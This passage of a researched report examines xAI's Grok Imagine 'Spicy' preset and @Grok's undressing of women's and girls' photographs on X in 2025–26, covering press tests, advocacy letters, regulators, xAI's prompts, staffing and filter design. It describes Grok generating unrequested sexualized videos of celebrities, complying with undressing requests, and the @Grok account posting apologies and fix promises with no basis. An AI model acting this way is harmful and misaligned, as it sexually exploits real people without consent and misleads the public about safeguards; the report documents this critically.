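Weatherbed also ran Spicy on other pictures from the same batch. In some of the videos, Swift only swayed or gestured at her clothes, but in several she removed most of them. When Weatherbed asked Grok directly for nude pictures, of Swift and of people in general, it returned blank squares. Grok did generate realistic pictures of children when asked. The Spicy option was still available for these, but it added only ordinary movement.

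xAI had blocked nudity at the prompt stage but then sold a preset that added it at the video stage. The result for children is to the company's credit. It also suggests that the system could withhold the preset depending on who was in the still image. xAI either had no equivalent safeguard for famous adults or had one that often failed. Recognizing a face is generally harder than estimating an age, but the software did not need to recognize anyone in this case, because the user had typed Taylor Swift's name a minute earlier. xAI could have used that name to switch Spicy off.

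TechCrunch, however, concluded that there were limits to how explicit the tool would get, after many of its spicier requests produced blurred pictures marked "moderated", ETCentric reported. TechCrunch also found some limits on depicting public figures, and Grok declined to show a pregnant Donald Trump, according to PetaPixel. Schwartz wrote that filters prevented actual nudity, but The Verge's video shows that this was wrong.

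The two sets of results are compatible because xAI checked some finished material, but did so unreliably. Other outlets also got mixed results. When Deadline asked for the actress Scarlett Johansson on a red carpet, the tool sometimes made a video in which she lifted her dress to show her underwear and sometimes blocked the result, according to Ticong. The BBC reported that Gizmodo got explicit videos of famous women, along with some that were blurred or replaced by a "video moderated" message.

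None of these reports gives the number of attempts or the share that Grok blocked, so a failure rate cannot be calculated from them. The BBC could not verify the videos independently. But a rare malfunction seems unlikely, because three newsrooms using different celebrities all got sexualized videos they had not asked for, and The Verge got one on its first try.

#### Women and men

Gizmodo also compared how the tool depicted men and women. According to Ticong's summary, requests involving women, including Melania Trump and Martha Washington, often produced topless or fully nude figures even without explicit direction to show nudity. Musk, Jeff Bezos and Barack Obama appeared only in a mild state of undress. The difference persisted when the requests were identical. For instance, a video of the actor Timothée Chalamet showed him taking off a shirt, while women in comparable videos ended up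 topless or naked.

Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University who helped draft a British law against sexual deepfakes, told the BBC that this was "not misogyny by accident, it is by design". McGlynn also said that unprompted nudity showed the misogynistic bias of much AI technology. The second charge differs from the first because a model trained on pictures from the web, where sexual images of women are far more common than those of men, could behave this way without anyone at xAI intending it. xAI had not disclosed its training data, so outsiders could not tell whether this had happened.

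The second charge is enough to fault the release. xAI had employees and influencers using the tool before the launch, and anyone who tried the preset on a dozen famous men and a dozen famous women would have noticed the pattern. Either nobody made that comparison, or somebody did and xAI released the preset anyway.

### Did Spicy work on photographs of real people?

Every video described so far began with an image that Grok had generated. The early coverage did not make clear whether Spicy would also undress a real woman in a photograph that a user had uploaded.

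The confusion started on 3 August, when an X user called ArikaHenry posted a clip and wrote that Imagine had "undressed this AI model for me". The Verge's launch story printed a screenshot with a caption saying that the option had undressed "the woman in the uploaded image", which on its own suggests a photograph of a real person. The user's wording, which PetaPixel reproduced, suggests that the woman was computer-generated, but it does not show whether the user uploaded the picture or generated it with Grok. The Verge also said that its reporters had not yet been able to test Spicy on uploaded pictures of real women.

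On 11 August, the groups behind the Consumer Federation's letter tested the tool and found that Grok did not offer Spicy for real photographs uploaded by users, but still offered it for pictures the tool had generated. This is good evidence because the groups were asking for an investigation, and their case would have been much stronger if the tool had undressed people in any photograph. EPIC repeated the finding on 20 August.

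On the present evidence, xAI kept the spicy preset away from uploaded photographs from 11 August at the latest, and probably from the start. But nobody seems to have published a test of real photographs from the first week, so xAI could have added the limit after The Verge's article. Law360's *Grok Makes Child Abuse Images For XAI's Profit, Victims Say* also reports on a later complaint that conflicts with this account, alleging that users could get spicy mode to make sexual content out of real people's pictures and videos. The complaint presents only one side's case. It also describes what Grok did in the winter of 2025–26, so the plaintiffs may have used "spicy mode" as a name for everything sexual that Grok produced.

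xAI did not publish an explanation of how the limit worked. The simplest rule would have depended on where the picture came from: Spicy for Grok's own pictures, no Spicy for the user's. Such a rule has a real advantage, because the software never has to work out whether an image shows a living person. But it treats everything Grok draws as fiction, which is false when the user has asked for somebody by name.

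This gap existed whether or not ArikaHenry's clip began with an upload. An image model learns famous faces from the pictures in its training data. When a user typed a celebrity's name, Grok could therefore generate a likeness without an uploaded photograph, so there was nothing for the upload check to examine. The app then treated the result like any other image it had generated. Gizmodo's Martha Washington is a clear example, since she died decades before anyone could have photographed her.

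The gap was much wider for celebrities than for everyone else. An image model can do little or nothing with a private person's name, and a written description would normally produce a stranger who fits it. The Consumer Federation argued that ordinary people were at risk too, because image models train on huge collections of photographs from the web. It cited research that found 102 million images of real people in one popular training set, even after attempts to clean it. An accidental resemblance is therefore possible, but to reliably produce a particular woman's face, a stalker or classmate would need to upload her photograph, and in August the limit on uploads was an obstacle to that.

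### The letter of 14 August

The Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, sent its letter on 14 August with 14 co-signers, including Common Sense Media, EPIC, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, Encode AI, Fairplay and the Tech Oversight Project. Its *Consumer Advocates Demand Investigation into Elon Musk’s Grok AI Tool* lists the recipients as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), all 93 federal prosecutors' offices, and the attorneys general of every state and the District of Columbia. RAINN, the largest American organization against sexual violence, did not sign but published its own statement that month, predicting in the title that the setting would lead to sexual abuse.

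The signers made several legal claims, of uneven strength:

| Claim | What the letter pointed to | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| xAI knowingly helped people make, share and host AI-generated NCII, which 38 states had outlawed | Nude videos resembling real people | Many such laws are aimed at the person who shares an image, not the maker of a tool |
| Unfair and deceptive business practices | The nude videos themselves, training on people's photos without notice, and the age check | Regulators must show unfairness or deception, but need not prove that a particular image was a crime |
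| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, or state age-verification laws | The preselected birth year | The federal act concerns data collected from children under 13, which the letter did not document |
| Right of publicity | Use of people's likenesses without consent | Usually a matter for the person depicted to pursue |

The second was the most practical, because a consumer-protection office can challenge a product's design without identifying a victim. Baltimore took this approach in its 2026 lawsuit. The argument about training data was the weakest part. xAI had not said what its model trained on, so the letter could say only that the data "likely" included many photographs of real people.

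The letter did not mention the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed in May, though several journalists did. The act requires platforms to promptly remove non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, but enforcement of that requirement would not begin until 2026. The requirement would also have little effect on videos that the app showed only to the person who requested them. xAI's own rules banned pornographic likenesses of real people, and the signers would have had an easier case if those rules had been legally binding.

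The letter also noted that xAI did not offer Spicy for uploaded photographs. It warned that xAI could lift this limit whenever it liked with a minor change to its moderation, and that the result would be "a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes".

Extending spicy mode to uploaded photographs was a small engineering step. By mid-August, Imagine could already animate an uploaded photograph with the other presets and undress a photorealistic figure that Grok had drawn. A rule in the app kept these two abilities separate, and a company can change such a rule in an afternoon. If a model has never learned to produce nudity, its owner has to retrain or replace it before offering such a feature.

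To argue that xAI was likely to drop the rule, the letter said that X and Musk had "a penchant for removing moderation safeguards under the guise of 'free speech'", citing a study of hate speech on X since Musk's purchase. That is a fair account of their record, but it is weaker evidence of what xAI would do next, since a company can be relaxed about offensive posts and still be strict about sexual images of real people. The torrent did arrive within five months, on the scale that The New York Times estimated, though mainly through requests to the @Grok account rather than through the preset.

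### What regulators did with it

The American recipients seem to have taken no public action on the letter before January 2026. The best evidence is the federation's follow-up of 5 January, *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (Winters, 2026). In it, Ben Winters, the federation's director of AI and privacy, reminded the same offices of the August request and urged them to "immediately and publicly open investigations", which suggests that none had announced one. He pointed out that regulators in India, Canada, Britain and elsewhere in Europe had begun to act, and asked what would lead to action in the United States if this did not. An office may have made confidential inquiries, which the federation's letters would not show.

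The silence is understandable, though not admirable, because in August the known victims were celebrities and journalists had made the videos that proved the problem. Most of the harm came later. Britain had a similar gap in its law, which banned making a pornographic deepfake of an adult only in connection with revenge porn. Parliament had passed a wider ban, but the government had not yet brought it into force. Baroness Owen, who had proposed the ban, told the BBC that the Swift videos showed why ministers should not delay any further.

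In January the Consumer Federation of America sent a new request to the FTC and the attorneys general, and this time also to the Federal Communications Commission and the Department of Justice, according to its *CFA Renews Urgent Call for Enforcement Against xAI*. By then millions of people had seen Grok's pictures in their feeds, and the response was much faster. Later that month 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI and named spicy mode among the product choices that had contributed to the problem, according to State AG Report's *AGs Demand xAI Do More to Stop Grok Deepfakes*. Oregon and Virginia sued on 23 November 2026, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Oregon Consumer Justice had signed the August letter 15 months earlier.

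### The preset from September to December

xAI kept Spicy through the autumn and seems to have gone on promoting it. An undated article, BetaNews' *Grok Imagine launches Spicy Mode, for 'edgier, more visually daring' creations*, announced that xAI had "officially added" the mode to Imagine. It was hardly new. The page links to news of OpenAI's Sora app passing a million downloads, which places it around October 2025, two months after the launch. The article may reflect a fresh round of publicity or an expanded version of the preset, and it is too thin to show which.

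The article describes the mode as a way for creators to explore "emotional and artistic freedom", a more respectable pitch than Musk's "maximum fun" in August. It also calls Imagine a "text-and-image-to-video system". If that is right, users no longer needed to make or choose a still first, and a check between the still and the video would have had less material to screen. Grok Imagine 1.0 certainly accepted text without an image, and it added dialogue.

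No test from the autumn comparable to the one on 11 August shows whether xAI still withheld Spicy from uploaded photographs, the point that mattered most to the letter's signers. In the letter of 5 January, Winters wrote only that the August tool "included friction for using real photos", a softer description than the federation had given at the time. Winters did not say that xAI had since removed the limit from the preset.

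By then the limit was still in place but had become easy to avoid, because it applied to only one menu item in Grok Imagine. People could bypass it by typing a request to @Grok under somebody's photograph. A *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 23 January, alleges that xAI added this ability in December 2025. That date is probably wrong, since @Grok had been editing pictures since the spring and xAI's December addition was the Edit image button.

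## xAI's rules and staffing for sexual content

xAI had banned pornographic pictures of real people seven months before it launched Spicy. In its Acceptable Use Policy, effective 2 January, xAI (2025) told users not to depict "likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" and not to sexualize or exploit children. The policy applied to everyone from casual users to business customers, and xAI could suspend or close the account of anyone who broke it.

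Both bans appeared in a list of illegal activities, alongside copyright infringement and phishing. xAI did not prohibit adult sexual content in general, so its rules allowed for Spicy. The word "pornographic" also left a gap, because few people would apply it to a fake picture of a colleague in a bikini, even though the picture may humiliate her. A separate ban on violating someone's privacy or "right to publicity" might have covered the picture, but an ordinary user would hardly have known that.

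By the summer of 2026 xAI had closed the gap in its policy. The version of 14 August, which now carries the name SpaceXSI (2026), forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons" and altering a real person's likeness "to depict them in an intimate or sexual context". It also covers "illegal, harmful, or abusive activities", not only illegal ones as in 2025, so it can apply where undressing an adult in a picture is still legal. xAI still permits sexual content in general. Its terms of service warn that Grok may produce "sexual situations", according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

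### What xAI told the model

Terms of use don't stop people who are willing to break them, so xAI also needed Grok itself to refuse requests. The system prompt was the quickest way to set what it refused. In May 2025 the company began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and promised to continue, as The Verge reported in *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. Few other major AI companies published theirs.

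The published files are an imperfect record of what Grok was running. In July 2025 Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, noticed that a line xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts had never appeared in the files. He criticized xAI for updating them by hand. The prompts for Grok's companion characters became public when Grok's website exposed them, 404 Media reported.

xAI also seems to have stopped publishing. In July it had responded to the antisemitic posts by changing the prompts and sharing the details on GitHub, Fortune (2025) reported. But in September 2026 xAI's GitHub page still gave 18 November 2025 as the date of the last update to the prompts. Copies made by outsiders show that xAI went on changing them after that.

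The version on GitHub when the scandal broke was a set of safety instructions for Grok 4. Belanger quoted parts of it in a January 2026 article for Ars Technica, *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”*. A GitHub user, pre63, posted a longer copy, *Safety Instructions*, last changed on 9 December 2025. The user does not say where the text came from, but it matches the passages in Ars Technica.

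xAI gave these instructions priority over all others. They forbid twelve activities, three of which concern children: making or distributing CSAM "including any fictional depictions", sexual exploitation, and advice on enticing a child. The other nine range from violent crime to drugs and cyberattacks. Sexual images of real adults are not on the list. The acceptable use policy did ban them, but in the longer copy xAI tells the model, "Do not enforce additional content policies." Read literally, that tells Grok to ignore the company's own rule against pornographic likenesses. xAI probably did not intend this. The next sentence removes restrictions on "fictional adult sexual content", so the likely target was prudish refusals to write fiction. Nobody outside the company knows how the model applied the instruction to photographs.

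xAI also told Grok to "assume good intent" and added that the words "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that somebody is underage. The same passage notes that AI-generated invoices are not necessarily fraudulent, which suggests a general effort to cut needless refusals. The advice is reasonable for conversation, since adults call each other girls and a 19-year-old is a teenager. It is bad advice for pictures. An image model has to give the person some apparent age, and five of the seven teenage years are below 18. It also undercut another safeguard. One of the classifiers that xAI described to Canada's Privacy Commissioner treated words such as "child" as a warning, while the company was telling the chatbot to read age words generously.

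Alex Georges, whose company AetherLab sells safeguards to AI developers, told Belanger that the "clear intent" standard meant nothing in practice, because users can hide their intent. X declined to comment.

Two later versions survive only in third-party copies. One is the prompt for Grok 4.1. An online archive titled *grok* has an undated prompt with the same core policies and a Grok 4.2 prompt dated 17 February 2026.

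| Version | Date | Adult sexual content | Children | Unclear requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 safety instructions | On GitHub by November 2025; copy of 9 December 2025 | No restrictions on fictional content | Refuse if the user "clearly" intends to make CSAM | Assume good intent |
| Core policies in the Grok 4.1 copy and the archive | Undated | No restrictions unless other instructions set them | No separate rule; a ban on helping with crime applies | No rule |
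| Grok 4.2 | 17 February 2026 | No restrictions | Refuse once the request is "explicitly clear" | Interpret them non-sexually |

The February rule on unclear requests is an improvement, because Grok had been adding sexual content that users had not asked for. The rule on children still applies only when the user is explicit.

The February copy also shows that when a user asks for a picture in chat, the chatbot writes a description of it and passes that to Grok Imagine. xAI's instructions for this step forbid images "promoting hate speech or violence" and do not mention undressing or consent. Filters elsewhere may have dealt with those. But the chatbot receives the whole conversation, so it is well placed to catch a user who is working toward a forbidden picture, and xAI had known about the problem for at least six weeks.

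### What the safety documents covered

xAI published its Risk Management Framework on 20 August 2025, about two weeks after it launched Imagine. In it, xAI (2025) dealt mainly with malicious use and loss of control, and concentrated on events that could kill more than a hundred people or do over $1 billion in damage. It set two numerical limits. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and had to be dishonest less than half the time on a test that pressures models to lie. For lesser crimes, xAI relied on a "basic refusal policy", under which it trained and instructed its models to decline requests that showed clear intent to commit a crime with a risk of severe harm. The sections on malicious use and loss of control contain no test or limit for sexual images.

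Most AI companies' frameworks focus on catastrophes, so the omission is not unique to xAI. However, xAI made the unusual claim that Grok's presence on X sped up its safety work, because the company monitored public interactions with the chatbot and responded rapidly to risks. If so, undressing requests posted in public threads should have been among the easiest kinds of misuse for xAI to notice.

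xAI's model cards mostly concern text. The *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) describes the company's usual method, which is to train the model on examples of correct refusals and then remind it of the safety policy in a fixed opening to the prompt. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) sorts the company's tests into abuse potential, "concerning propensities" such as deception, and dual-use capabilities such as hacking. The *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a model that produces only text and uses Grok Imagine for pictures. None of the three is a card for Grok Imagine, so xAI could report thorough tests of a chatbot without measuring how often the image model generated images undressing people.

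Belanger quotes another xAI report, from August 2025, in which the company wrote that Grok could refuse users with a clear intent to exploit children without refusing the merely curious. That distinction makes some sense for questions but is much less useful for pictures, because a picture that sexually exploits a child is just as illegal if the person who requested it was curious.

xAI replaced the framework on 30 December 2025, as complaints about Grok's pictures were mounting. xAI (2025) wrote the new one to comply with a California law on transparency in advanced AI, and again organized it around two major categories of risk.

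### What workers and former staff described

xAI employs hundreds of "AI tutors", who label Grok's outputs so that engineers can use their judgments to improve it. In September 2025 Business Insider published accounts from some of these workers. Its reporters interviewed more than 30 current and former employees, of whom 12 had dealt with sexually explicit material, including requests for CSAM, according to Republic World's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Faces New Controversy*. Some said they had also come across AI-generated CSAM. A request shows only what a user wanted, but the images suggest that some such requests had succeeded, on Grok or on another tool.

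Some of the explicit material came from an internal program called Project Rabbit, in which workers transcribed users' conversations with Grok. xAI paused the project in spring 2025, later resumed it, and ended it in August, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI faced internal controversy over ‘Project Rabbit’* (2025).

Particle.news' *xAI Workers Describe Exposure to Explicit Material and AI-Generated CSAM* adds that xAI filed no reports of AI-generated CSAM in 2024 with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such reports. xAI's acceptable use policy promises to report suspected material there, but the policy dates from January 2025, and xAI had its own image generator for only the last three weeks of 2024. Figures for 2025 would be a fairer test of whether xAI keeps that promise.

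In the spring of 2025, xAI asked its human data team to sign a waiver accepting exposure to "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content". Siddiqui and colleagues at The Washington Post obtained a copy, and two former employees confirmed receiving it. The Post also had a note in which human resources told the team to ask job candidates whether they would be comfortable with explicit material. Neither document proves much alone, since content moderators at any large platform see disturbing material.

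Three people told the Post that xAI had originally advised staff on several teams to skip sexual material when labeling data, so that Grok would not learn to make it. Two said this had changed by summer 2025, and one of the people, who worked with the image generator, had permission to label AI-generated nudes. Labels can also train a filter to recognize nudity, so the change does not by itself show that xAI was teaching Grok to produce it. The purpose is clearer for audio, where an employee described regularly training Grok on sexually explicit conversations, sometimes with depictions of sexual violence. Outsiders can do little to check such accounts. The *xAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a university center that studies large AI models, gives the company a score of 0 for disclosing which data from its own products it uses in training.

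Two people said xAI's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, when OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. The Post says the team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, so a larger team might not have worked on altered photographs. Two people said X's safety staff had repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Two also said the staff had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. Musk, xAI and X did not respond to the Post's detailed questions. After the scandal, xAI advertised new safety jobs, including one for building software to detect abuse and threats to children's safety.

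#### Musk's objections and three departures

Gold's January 2026 CNN article, *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*, cites one unnamed person with knowledge of xAI who said Musk had met with staff from several xAI teams in the preceding weeks and "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok Imagine. The same person said Musk had long objected to "over-censoring". A second person, with knowledge of X, said staff had consistently raised concerns about inappropriate content, including with Musk directly. xAI's only reply to CNN was its automatic message to reporters, "Legacy Media Lies".

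If the first account is right, Grok Imagine still had restrictions that winter that Musk disliked, but the account does not identify them. He may have wanted fewer refusals of requests for nude images of invented adults, in line with the standard for nudity he set out in January, or he may have been complaining about blocked images unrelated to sex.

Around the time of the meeting, three people announced on X that they were leaving xAI: Vincent Stark, the head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led safety work on reasoning and post-training (the later stage of training, which shapes a model's behavior); and Alex Chen, who led work on Grok's personality and behavior. The Post dates the departures to early December. Neither CNN nor the Post quotes any of the three on their reasons.

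The evidence does not show that Musk's objections drove the three out, or that their departure caused the scandal. xAI was losing people for other reasons too. In February 2026, former employees said in The Verge's *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* that they were frustrated with constantly trying to catch up with OpenAI. And xAI had launched Spicy, changed its labeling rules and last updated its published prompts before the three left. At most, their departure left fewer senior people to respond when the requests multiplied a few weeks later.

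Staffing and oversight at X may have mattered as much. Gold cites The Information's report that in November X laid off half of an engineering team whose work included trust and safety. People at both companies told CNN that X's safety team had little or no oversight of what Grok posted.

The harshest criticism came from two unnamed former employees who spoke to The Verge. One said that "there is zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder. The first statement is an exaggeration, since xAI had filters and refusal training, however poorly they worked. The Verge also noted that a new organization chart Musk had shared on X did not mention a safety team, but this is weak evidence because safety staff can work in other teams.

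These accounts broadly agree, but reporters at different outlets may have interviewed some of the same people. There is strong evidence that xAI deliberately took on sexual content in 2025, since the waiver exists and the company sold the products, but much weaker evidence that Musk personally prevented safeguards against undressing. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk and who appeared in some of Grok's sexualized images, told the Post that Musk would show her messages asking engineers to make Grok "more 'based'". She is one of the few named witnesses, but she was in a custody dispute with Musk, and "based" usually refers to politics.

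### Separating permitted images from forbidden ones

xAI's early labeling rule reflected a sound idea: a model that has not learned to make sexual images is easier to control. Once a model has learned it, training alone cannot reliably limit the ability to invented adults. Image models learn faces, bodies, clothing and apparent age as features that they can combine in new ways, which is how they draw scenes that nobody has photographed. A company can remove every sexual picture of a child from its training data and still end up with a model that combines what it learned about nudity from adults with what it learned about children from family photographs.

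xAI can train the model to avoid making sexual images of children, because children are usually recognizable by sight. Images don't show whether an adult is a real person or has consented, so the software around the model has to get that information from another source.

The source of a face is the most useful clue to whether an image shows a real person who has not agreed to its use. A company could assume that every photograph uploaded or already on X shows such a person, and refuse to undress anyone in it. It could also block nudity whenever a written request names somebody. These rules would block some harmless requests, such as an adult's edit of a self-portrait, and would miss accidental likenesses. But they would stop most deliberate abuse without requiring software to recognize faces. xAI's August limit on Spicy for uploads applied a version of the first rule to one menu item.

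A more expensive solution is to build two models, one that generates nude fictional adults from written descriptions and accepts no photographs, and another that edits photographs and is trained without nude images. xAI instead used Grok Imagine for both jobs. The editing model could still put a woman in a bikini, since it would learn what swimwear looks like from ordinary holiday photographs.

Filters do the remaining work, and the number of images makes it hard. Musk claimed that Imagine generated more than 20 million images on its second full day. If, for illustration, 1 percent of 20 million images were forbidden, and a filter caught 99 percent of those but wrongly blocked 1 percent of the rest, it would let through 2,000 forbidden images that day and block about 198,000 acceptable ones. A stricter setting would let fewer forbidden images through but block more acceptable ones, and users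 would complain about the blocked images.

A second filter helps only if it catches images the first one misses. If each misses 10 percent of forbidden images and their errors are unrelated, 1 percent get past both. Georges told Belanger that when an image generator checks its own pictures, the biases that led to a bad one are also likely to affect the check. Georges recommended blocking obviously malicious requests, flagging suspicious ones, and checking every finished picture with several separate systems. The last step is necessary because even an innocent request for a swimming school advertisement could produce a sexualized image of a child if the model has learned to associate the subject with young people in revealing clothes.

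Georges sells this kind of checking and acknowledged not knowing how xAI's safeguards worked. Belanger's impression that xAI relied on Grok to police itself goes too far, given the filters the company described to the Privacy Commissioner. But CNN's source at xAI questioned whether the company still used outside tools from Thorn and Hive to look for CSAM or had begun to rely on Grok. Thorn said it no longer worked directly with X, and Hive did not reply. If xAI did switch to Grok, its checks would have become more likely to share the generator's mistakes.

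Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told CNN that a company "can absolutely build guardrails" that scan a picture for a child and make the model more cautious. He said these guardrails would slow responses, require more computing and lead to some refusals of harmless requests. xAI had promised its customers that it would avoid such refusals.

xAI can fairly say that no set of safeguards is perfect. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford told PBS that effective ones are really difficult to build, because users find creative ways around them even when a company acts in good faith. Musk made a similar argument in January, attributing unexpected results to "adversarial hacking" of Grok's prompts. That would account for some failures. It does not fit the experience of the worker on Grok's image generator who spoke to the Post. This person had often seen requests to undress someone since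 the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90 percent of the time. The figure is one unnamed person's recollection, but even if the true rate was half that, Grok would have complied with nearly half of the requests, which is too many to blame on hacking.

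## Undressing requests to Grok on X, May 2025 to January 2026

People were using Grok to undress women on X three months before xAI launched Spicy. Maiberg (2025) described the practice on 6 May 2025 in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X*, an article for the technology site 404 Media. Users replied to a woman's photograph and asked the @Grok account to take her clothes off, and the account answered in the same thread with a picture of her in a bikini or lingerie. Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, had alerted the site to the practice. At that point @Grok had been able to edit existing pictures for about a month.

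Newcombe wrote in Gizmodo's follow-up that the Grok account refused to make anyone fully nude and occasionally replied with a link to a separate chat instead of posting the picture. Dozens of users seemed to be making these requests, and the practice had apparently become popular first in Kenya.

xAI seems to have changed something within weeks. Grok began answering such requests with "I can't help with that", according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*. But a refusal to remove clothes is a narrow fix, because a user can get nearly the same picture by asking for a different outfit. The worker on Grok's image generator who told The Washington Post that Grok complied with about 90 percent of undressing requests was describing the months since that spring. If that recollection is even roughly right, the fix either covered few requests or did not last.

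The groups that wrote to American regulators in August worried that xAI might extend Spicy to uploaded photographs. @Grok had already undressed women in real photographs without Spicy, using the older Aurora model.

Nudify apps had existed for years, but they took more effort. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) divides the older process into four steps: finding a tool, getting a photograph, making the fake in private, and posting it. On X, anyone could replace all four steps by tagging Grok in a one-sentence reply to a woman's photograph, and Grok's response was itself a public post.

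### The Edit image button

X added the Edit image button to its website on 23 and 24 December 2025. Creative Bloq collected users' reactions. One user complained on 24 December that anyone could now edit a picture and that there seemed to be no way to turn this off. Another told people not to post photographs from real life, for their own safety.

On 25 December Musk shared a video demonstration of image editing and told followers to try it. According to PetaPixel, the video shows a user adding two children to a photograph of a couple. PetaPixel also noted that X did not notify the person whose picture was edited.

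Most of the early anger came from artists. Some had been protecting their work with Glaze and Nightshade, programs that make small changes to a picture to disrupt AI training. PiunikaWeb explained that these didn't work against the button, because Grok was editing a single picture rather than training on a collection. But one X user pointed out that the button put everyone on the site at risk, because people could use it on family photographs. Users had publicly identified the danger within about two days of the button's release, while Musk was advertising it.

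The button mainly made an existing ability easier to find, although the people who complained treated it as new. It also left fewer traces, because a woman might see a notification when @Grok posted an altered picture of her in a thread, but not when somebody used the button and didn't post the result.

### The spread at New Year

On 31 December Musk posted a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body superimposed on it. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, date the surge of interest in Grok's image editing to these posts. A screenshot in PetaPixel's *Sickening Photo Trend on X Sees Women’s Clothing Being Removed by Grok* (2026) shows that Musk requested the bikini picture himself and replied "Perfect" to it. The same article says the bikini trend began with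 famous people.

Shortly before midnight that night, Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photograph of herself in a red dress, in bed with her cat. The next day she saw notifications that strangers were asking Grok to put her in a bikini. She told Reuters that she assumed Grok would refuse (*Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women*, 2026), but nearly naked pictures of her were soon circulating on X. When she protested there, other users asked Grok for more explicit versions.

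Yukari's experience shows how one altered picture could lead to more. Each appeared in a public thread where others could copy the request, and a complaint drew more attention to the original photograph. Reporting a picture to X instead was unreliable. Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which X removed no non-consensual sexual images within three weeks of their being reported as such, but quickly removed images reported for copyright infringement.

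The targets soon included children. Users had Grok put the 14-year-old actress Nell Fisher in a bikini, and the writer Ashley St. Clair said Grok had undressed photographs of her taken when she was 14, according to Dawn's *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot is facing widespread backlash on X* (2026). Other requests seem to have been meant mainly to degrade people. Indicator reported that Grok put a bikini on the body of Renée Good, whom an American immigration officer had killed in Minneapolis on 7 January, and accepted a request to add a swastika bikini to a photograph of a Holocaust survivor.

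Musk was still treating the trend as a joke on 2 January, responding with laughing emojis to bikini edits of famous people and to a user who compared their feed to a bar packed with women in bikinis. On 3 January he warned that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". On 8 January X limited @Grok's image generation to paying subscribers.

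### The apologies Grok wrote

In the first days of January, many news outlets reported that Grok or xAI had admitted fault, quoting a post by the @Grok account: "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." Fatimah attributed the words to Grok. The Decoder reported in *Grok's image editing tool generated sexualized images of children* that the discovery of such images had forced xAI to respond and that the company had acknowledged the lapses.

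That was a mistake, because the @Grok account is a chatbot and it generated the post in reply to a user. A language model produces an answer that fits the question, and an apology is a likely answer to an accusation. It has no information about what xAI's engineers are working on unless somebody supplies it. Dawn reported that xAI said Grok's replies were AI-generated and did not represent official statements. The post happened to be correct that safeguards had failed, but it is not evidence that xAI had found the fault or was fixing it.

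The same applies to an earlier "apology", which AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) lists under 28 December, for a sexualized picture of two girls who looked between 12 and 16. It also applies to Grok's promises to users who publicly asked it not to alter their photographs. X offered no setting that blocked such edits, and nothing suggests that a promise in one thread affected what Grok did in another.

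X Safety, an official company account, first responded on Saturday 3 January, after nearly a week of complaints. Its position was almost the opposite of what Grok had written. It blamed users for prompting Grok to make CSAM and threatened them with suspension and legal consequences. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) noted that X Safety did not apologize for how Grok worked.

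### What each count measured

Reuters made the smallest count. On 2 January its reporters reviewed ten minutes of public requests to Grok, starting around midday US Eastern time, and found 102 attempts to put people in bikinis. Most of the targets were young women, though a few requests concerned men, politicians and, in one case, a monkey. Grok fully complied at least 21 times and partly complied seven times. It therefore complied at least partly with at least 27 percent of the requests, well below the 90 percent the Post worker recalled. Grok may not yet have answered some of the requests, and most of them disappeared from X within 90 minutes.

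*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, examined 20,000 images that @Grok posted from 25 December to 1 January, collected without filtering by content. Bouchaud used Google's Gemini model to assess whether each image showed a person, the person's apparent age and gender, and whether they wore "minimal attire" such as underwear or a bikini. Gemini placed 53 percent of the images in that category, and 81 percent of those showed women. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and got similar shares.

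Gemini also classified 2 percent of the images, or about 400, as showing someone who looked 18 or younger. Many of these pictures were innocent, and a person who looks 18 may be an adult, so this figure is not a count of sexualized children. Bouchaud reviewed this group by hand and found 30 images of young, sometimes very young, women and girls in minimal attire. In most of the other cases Bouchaud described, a teenage girl posted a photograph of herself with a harmless request to Grok, and men then replied asking for sexualized versions.

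About 8,500 users had requested the 20,000 images in Bouchaud's data, an average of fewer than three each. Among requesters whose profile had a recognizable face or first name, about 83 percent appeared to be male. In a separate collection of 50,000 posts mentioning @Grok, 95 percent were replies, nearly all of them under somebody else's post. Many of these posts just asked Grok a question, so the last figure does not measure undressing requests. Canada's Privacy Commissioner later found that xAI had planned for a few malicious people, but Bouchaud's partial sample of images alone involved 8,500 users.

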